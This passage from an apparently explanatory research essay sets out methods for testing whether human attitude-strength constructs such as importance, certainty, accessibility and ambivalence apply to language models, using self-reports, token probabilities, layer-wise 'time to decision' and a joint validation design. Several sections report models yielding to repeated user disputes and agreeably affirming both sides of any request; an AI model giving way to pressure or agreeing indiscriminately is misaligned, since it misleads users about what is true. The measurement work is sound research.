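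Dies and her co-authors start from the idea that a model can find two claims equally probable but hold one more securely. A model might be as sure that Oslo is in Norway as that Paris is in France, yet also find it plausible that Oslo is in Sweden. To test a claim, they take each of the other statements the model does not reject and check whether the claim's probability stays above a threshold when the model takes that statement as given. The claim's graded stability is the share of statements for which it does, so a claim that stays above the threshold for 150 of 200 statements has a stability of .75. They estimated these probabilities from the activations of 12 models, for statements about cities, medicines and word meanings.

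A claim's probability alone explained less than half of the variation in its stability (a median R² of .39 to .47, depending on the subject). The researchers then paired claims that had nearly the same probability but different stability, and had a user dispute each claim three times. In 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject, the model's support moved more, on average, for the less stable claims. The 95 per cent interval excluded zero in only 12 of the 36, and in one of those 12 support moved more for the more stable claims.

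The study calculated stability without using the challenges, and its matching on probability shows that stability adds information beyond probability. Both features are worth copying. But the study covered only facts and collected no self-reports. Its measure of movement also counts both gains and losses in support, so a claim would look unstable if the model defended it more firmly after each challenge.

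A fuller test can mostly use existing methods. Lin's *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2026) describes how to validate a psychological measure for models before drawing conclusions from it. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts Campbell and Fiske's checks to 56 AI benchmarks. It tests whether benchmarks for the same ability rank models more similarly than benchmarks for different abilities do.

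### Two measures for each attribute

Each attribute needs at least one self-report and one operational measure, which a researcher derives from what the model does.

| Attribute | Self-report | Operational measure | What the operational measure may reflect instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance | Rating of how much the value matters | How often the value wins conflicts with other values | Details of the scenarios |
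| Certainty | Confidence from 0 to 100 | Token probability, or agreement across samples | Extremity, on a yes/no question |
| Extremity | Rating of how extreme the view is | Distance of the most likely answer from the midpoint | A habit of choosing certain numbers |
| Accessibility | Rating of how readily the view came to mind | Layer at which the answer settles, or how early the value comes up unprompted | How close the options are |
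| Ambivalence | Rating of how mixed the view is | Separate assessments of the good and the bad | Readiness to grant any request |

For measuring how important values are to a model, asking it to choose between them has an advantage over asking it to rate each one. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) had models score how strongly items reflected a value. Comparisons between items agreed with human labels 84.2 per cent of the time, against 77.4 per cent for separate ratings. But a ranking can't show how important the values are overall, since a model that gives little importance to any value would still rank one first.

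Inferring values from choices also requires someone to label each option with the value it serves. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), which infers values from clinical decisions, found that corrupting 5 per cent of these labels changed the estimated weights of the values by 2.3 percentage points on average, and corrupting 30 per cent changed them by 7.5 points. At least two people should therefore label the options independently.

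A certainty measure can pass one quality test and fail another. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) found that two standard measures of whether confidence matches accuracy were strongly related, but neither could replace a test of whether confidence stays stable when the prompt changes.

### Accessibility without a retrieval time

Psychologists measure accessibility by how fast people answer. A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, passes every token through the same number of layers, so a single-token answer takes the same amount of computation whether the question is easy or hard. The delay a user notices depends mostly on the length of the text and how busy the servers are.

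Reasoning length could substitute for response time, because some models write more before answering some questions than others. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (Davidson, 2025) compared the two measures on a task with no correct answer. Six models and 1,854 people saw pairs of invented social media posts and chose the one more likely to violate a hate speech policy. When both posts contained the same slur, which removed the easiest way to choose, people took 31 per cent longer and the models wrote 51 to 306 per cent more reasoning.

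For single decisions, reasoning length and response time correlated at .15 to .19. The correlations rose to between .85 and .93 when Davidson grouped decisions by the kinds of offensive language in the two posts and averaged each group. Reasoning length may therefore help to rank types of question, but it is a weak guide to any one answer.

Davidson's manipulation also varied how close the two options were, which is different from accessibility. A moderator may know immediately what she thinks of each post but still need time to decide which is worse.

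Other factors also affect the length of a model's reasoning. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) found that longer questions took people longer to answer (r = .67), so it controlled for prompt length before comparing people with models. *Performative Thinking?* (2025) tested transformers trained from scratch on the steps of a search algorithm and found that the length of their reasoning was only loosely related to problem complexity.

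Reasoning length also overlaps with certainty. Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *U-Space*, tested how well measures of uncertainty distinguish wrong answers from right ones. In comparisons of one wrong and one right answer, length alone identified the wrong one about 69 per cent of the time, compared with about 71 per cent for the best measure they tested. A researcher who used length to measure accessibility and one of these measures for certainty might find a strong correlation even if both reflected the same attribute.

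Another approach is to look at how early in the network an answer forms. Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025), in *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, applied the network's last step, which turns activations into token probabilities, to every earlier layer to get a provisional answer at each one. They define "time to decision" as the layer from which the correct answer stays ahead of a rival.

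When a question had a tempting wrong answer, the models' answers settled in later layers. For example, when asked for the capital of Illinois, the mid-sized OLMo 2 13B tended to favour the bigger city (Chicago) in its middle layers and the correct one (Springfield) only later, and it showed the same pattern for other capitals. Measures of how predictions develop across layers also improved predictions of people's response times and errors over using the final probabilities alone.

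A question about values has no correct answer, but a researcher can use the model's own final answer instead. If a model has 40 layers and "honesty" stays ahead of "loyalty" from layer 24 onwards, its relative time to decision is 24/40, or .60. An answer that wins by a small margin may also settle late, so the analysis has to control for the final probability. *The Depth of a Prediction* (2026) warns that such layer measures are numerous and strongly correlated, which makes it easy to find one that fits by chance. Researchers should choose one in advance and evaluate it on new data. They also need access to the weights, which excludes most leading models. Hu and her co-authors tested models that had not been trained as assistants, so the method still needs to be tested on chatbots.

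Word association looks like a third option, because it comes from a test of human response speed. In the Implicit Association Test, people sort words faster when the categories that share a key fit together in their minds. In the version for models that Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, used, the model reads a list of words about careers and family and attaches a man's or a woman's name to each. The score is

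share of career words given a man's name + share of family words given a woman's name − 1

If a model gives men's names to six of seven career words and women's names to five of seven family words, it scores .86 + .71 − 1 = .57. A model that assigned names at random would average zero.

Turning on reasoning reduced the average score across 15 stereotypes from .59 to .18 in Claude Opus 4.1, while Llama 3.3 70B stayed at .46. Reasoning did not reduce the score for neutral words that tend to appear alongside positive or negative words, such as "restore" and "cause". The score therefore seems to depend partly on how developers have trained a model to handle stereotypes.

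The word association test for models doesn't measure speed. Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal*, gave people the timed test and models the word list. They point out that "implicit" refers to an automatic process in people but to a method of asking in models. A word association score shows which way an association points and how consistent it is, but not how quickly the answer comes, so it is a poor measure of accessibility.

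Time to decision is the best candidate for measuring accessibility in open models. A second measure, which works for any model, is how early honesty comes up in the answer to a dilemma that doesn't mention it. If the two measures disagree, neither should be called a measure of accessibility.

If the measures agree, researchers can try Berger's experiment, in which repeating an attitude made it more accessible to people but did not make them more certain of it. Because models tend to copy repeated text, the experiment should also repeat a statement the model rejects. If that statement comes to settle just as early, the effect comes from copying.

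### Ambivalence and ignorance

If a model answers "yes" half the time when asked whether doctors should always tell dying patients the truth, it may have strong reasons on both sides or no relevant reasons at all. Researchers can distinguish these two cases, as they can with people, by asking for separate ratings of the good and bad aspects of always telling the truth.

The choice of index matters less for balanced views than for one-sided ones. *Audio-Text Cross-Attention with Psycholinguistic Support Features for Ambivalence/Hesitancy Recognition* (2026) also mentions a simpler index, the smaller of the two ratings. This index is 1 for both a strongly one-sided view (ratings of 5 and 1) and a weak, balanced one (1 and 1), whereas the usual index is −1 for the first and 1 for the second.

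Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test for facts in *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*. They asked six models, in separate prompts, whether they could verify an answer and whether they could refute it. The models claimed they could do both about 30 per cent of the time. Flagship models claimed they could do neither about 11 per cent of the time, and smaller models about 20 per cent. A single true/false question would not have distinguished "both" from "neither".

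However, a model may claim both simply because it is agreeable. On one set of questions, GPT models claimed both 59.0 per cent of the time and neither only 0.1 per cent of the time, while Claude models claimed both 19.6 per cent of the time and neither 30.4 per cent. A model that granted every request would verify and refute everything. Researchers can detect this agreeableness by also asking about things with hardly any drawbacks, such as clean drinking water. If a model rates the bad side of clean water at 4 out of 5, its 4 for the bad side of honesty is weak evidence about its attitude to honesty.

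Asking for written reasons instead of ratings does not avoid this problem, since models can argue well for almost anything. Researchers can learn more by asking the model for a decision and an explanation, then having people judge how much weight the model's explanation gives to the other side unprompted.

Activations might provide a third measure. Braun and colleagues looked for directions in a model's activations that correspond to ambiguity, missing information, conflicting evidence and general doubt. They began with words for each kind of doubt, subtracted words for the matching kind of certainty, and used the Jacobian lens to find the directions. In one example, Qwen3.5 27B answered whether Hamlet was left-handed and whether he loved Ophelia. The readings pointed to missing information where the model wrote that Shakespeare never specifies Hamlet's handedness, and to conflicting evidence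 where it said he loved her despite his cruelty.

A test of ambivalence needs this distinction, but the evidence for it is mostly examples. The main benchmarks measured whether an overall score could detect wrong answers, not whether the method identified the right kind of doubt. Braun and colleagues also made the four directions perpendicular, so they would look distinct even if the states behind them were not. Prompts about conflicting evidence brought up words such as "controversial", which may reflect public disagreement more than conflict in the model's own answer.

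A model may refuse to take sides because its training discourages opinions on the subject, even if it doesn't have mixed views. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025) measures neutrality by how often a model declares a tie between two positions, and finds that this rate changes depending on whether the model is answering, judging or debating. Self-reports of mixed views may also be unreliable. *CLASH* (2025) finds that models are poor at recognising when a person would be ambivalent about a high-stakes dilemma, though reporting their own ambivalence is a different task.

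### What counts as a subject

In research on people, the subjects are people. In research on models, a researcher can compare models or compare the values of one model, and the answers can be opposite. In this invented case, two models rate three values on scales from 0 to 10:

| Value | Model A, certainty | Model A, importance | Model B, certainty | Model B, importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 3 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
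| Loyalty | 4 | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| Fairness | 5 | 3 | 8 | 6 |

Within each model, certainty and importance correlate at −1, so a model is less certain of the values it rates as more important. If a researcher pools all six pairs of ratings across models, the correlation is +.54.

The pooled correlation is positive only because the models differ. Certainty and importance both average 4 in model A and 7 in model B. To calculate the correlation, the researcher multiplies each certainty rating's deviation from the overall mean of 5.5 by the matching deviation for importance, then adds the products. The gap between the models contributes +13.5 to this sum and the differences within models contribute −4, for a total of 9.5. Dividing that by 17.5, the sum of squares for either rating, gives .54. The gap may reflect greater certainty and importance in model B, or just a tendency to give higher ratings.

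Strength measures can be correlated across models, one value at a time, or across values within one model. Comparing models is closest to the usual design in human studies, but it takes more than two models, because two points always lie on a straight line. Comparing values within a model shows whether the values most important to it are also the ones it is most certain about. This is more useful to someone who wants to know which of a chatbot's values will give way.

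A correlation within one model may still reflect a pattern that models share. If nearly all models rate honesty as important and also defend it well, importance will seem to predict resistance in each of them. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), the average behaviour of other models predicted a model's behaviour far better than the model's description of itself did.

Researchers can remove what models share by subtracting the model's average and the value's average from each rating, then adding back the overall average. Suppose a model rates the importance of honesty at 9 and averages 7 across all values, while the average across all models is 8 for honesty and 6 overall. The adjusted score is 9 − 7 − 8 + 6 = 0, so the model rates honesty as one would expect from these averages. If the adjusted scores still predict resistance, the ratings carry information about the individual model.

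Repeated runs of one model are not separate subjects. Lin recommends deciding on the unit of analysis before collecting data.

Related models are not fully independent either, because they share training data and methods. Suppose a study has 40 models in eight families of five, and 70 per cent of the variance in both importance and resistance lies between families. For estimating the correlation between the two, the 40 models are then worth about

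40 / (1 + 4 × .70 × .70) = 13.5

independent ones. The correlation would have to reach about .53 to differ reliably from zero, instead of the .31 that would be enough with 40 unrelated models.

Researchers can also mistake model size for a psychological factor. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, warns that when researchers fit factor models to the benchmark scores of many language models, the dominant factor often reflects little more than the number of parameters. A general factor of attitude strength could likewise reflect size if larger models are both more certain and harder to persuade.

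### The joint test step by step

1. Choose the objects and write down the predictions. Thirty values and 30 facts would be a reasonable start. The values should include some that models reject, and the facts should range from near guesses to things that every model knows.
2. Measure each attribute in at least two ways, with several wordings and with scales that run in both directions. Lin cites a test of reasoning about beliefs on which GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.5 per cent to zero when an object was on a box instead of in it.
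3. Ask every question in a fresh conversation. One answer can affect the next, and a request for a confidence score can itself change resistance, as Huang and colleagues found.
4. Measure resistance with new material. Each object should face opposing opinions, disputes, and weak and strong arguments, along with a control conversation that has no pressure.
5. Measure behaviour in tasks that never name the value, such as writing a reference for a mediocre employee. People should rate the results. If other models help, they should not rate models from their own developer, a rule that Contreras followed.
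6. Record possible rival explanations, including model size, accuracy, prompt length and answers to unrelated questionnaire items that reveal a shared response factor.
7. Analyse differences between models and within models separately, with models grouped by family. Then leave out one family at a time, and test whether the attributes predict its resistance and behaviour.
8. Change one attribute and see whether the others follow. For example, researchers could finetune a model on documents that link a value to many others, and check whether its importance rises without its certainty.

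With three wordings and ten runs for each measure, steps 2 and 3 take about 18,000 short conversations per model. Using token probabilities reduces that number, because one run gives the whole answer distribution.

Some measures could easily serve as both predictor and outcome. If researchers measure importance by choices between values and then use similar choices as the behaviour to predict, the prediction is circular. It is also circular if they use agreement across samples to measure both certainty and stability. Extremity and certainty often come from the same set of answers, so researchers should calculate them from different runs. Otherwise a chance cluster of 7s would raise both.

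### Rival predictions

The table gives the correlations expected under three explanations, using invented but plausible figures. Each measure correlates at .70 with whatever it measures, and a response habit adds .20 to the correlation between any two self-reports. In the explanation with several factors, importance and certainty themselves correlate at .40. In the last explanation, the self-reports reflect only the habit and random error.

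| Measures | One strength factor | Several related factors | Response habit only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance rating and importance in choices | .49 | .49 | 0 |
| Importance rating and certainty rating | .69 | .40 | .20 |
| Importance rating and token probability | .49 | .20 | 0 |

The other two rows can show whether there is one factor or several, but the correlation between the two ratings can't, because a stronger habit could produce either .40 or .69 by itself. If there is one factor, an importance rating should predict token probability as well as it predicts the model's choices between values. If there are several, it should predict the choices better.

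The two explanations also predict different outcomes. If there is a single factor, one combined score should predict both resistance and behaviour, and no individual attribute should improve those predictions much. If there are several factors, importance might predict what a model does in a task while certainty predicts which alternatives it rejects, as in the study of voters. Changing one attribute should shift all of them if there is a single factor, but only some if there are several.

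All the scales in a questionnaire use the same method, so the usual test of discriminant validity, which Li and colleagues applied, is not enough here.

### Results that would count against borrowing the constructs

Finding several factors would not be a reason to abandon the human constructs, since human attitudes show the same pattern. Finding that most of a model's values are weak would not be a reason either, because a valid measure of strength can give low scores.

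Disagreement between measures of the same attribute would be much more damaging. If importance ratings were reliable but unrelated to choices between values, researchers would have no reason to say that both measure importance. A bad questionnaire might explain one such failure. If the failure recurred with new wordings and scenarios, the better conclusion would be that the term used for people does not fit the model.

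Token probability already helps to predict which factual answers a model will change. Importance, ambivalence and accessibility would also be of little use if they did not improve those predictions for model families left out of the analysis, or if the improvement disappeared after researchers controlled for model size or subtracted what all models share.

A measure that predicts opposite outcomes in different model families would be a further warning. For example, certainty might go with resistance to change in one family and with giving way in another. Ambivalence might explain this, since certainty can make mixed attitudes easier to change. If it doesn't, certainty scores don't mean the same thing in both families, and their averages can't be meaningfully compared.

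Validation results may differ between attributes, and between values and facts. For example, certainty might pass for facts but fail for values, while accessibility fails for both. Lin recommends renaming a construct that fails validation, so if a model's time to decision doesn't predict how well its attitude holds up, researchers should report it as a number of layers, not as accessibility.
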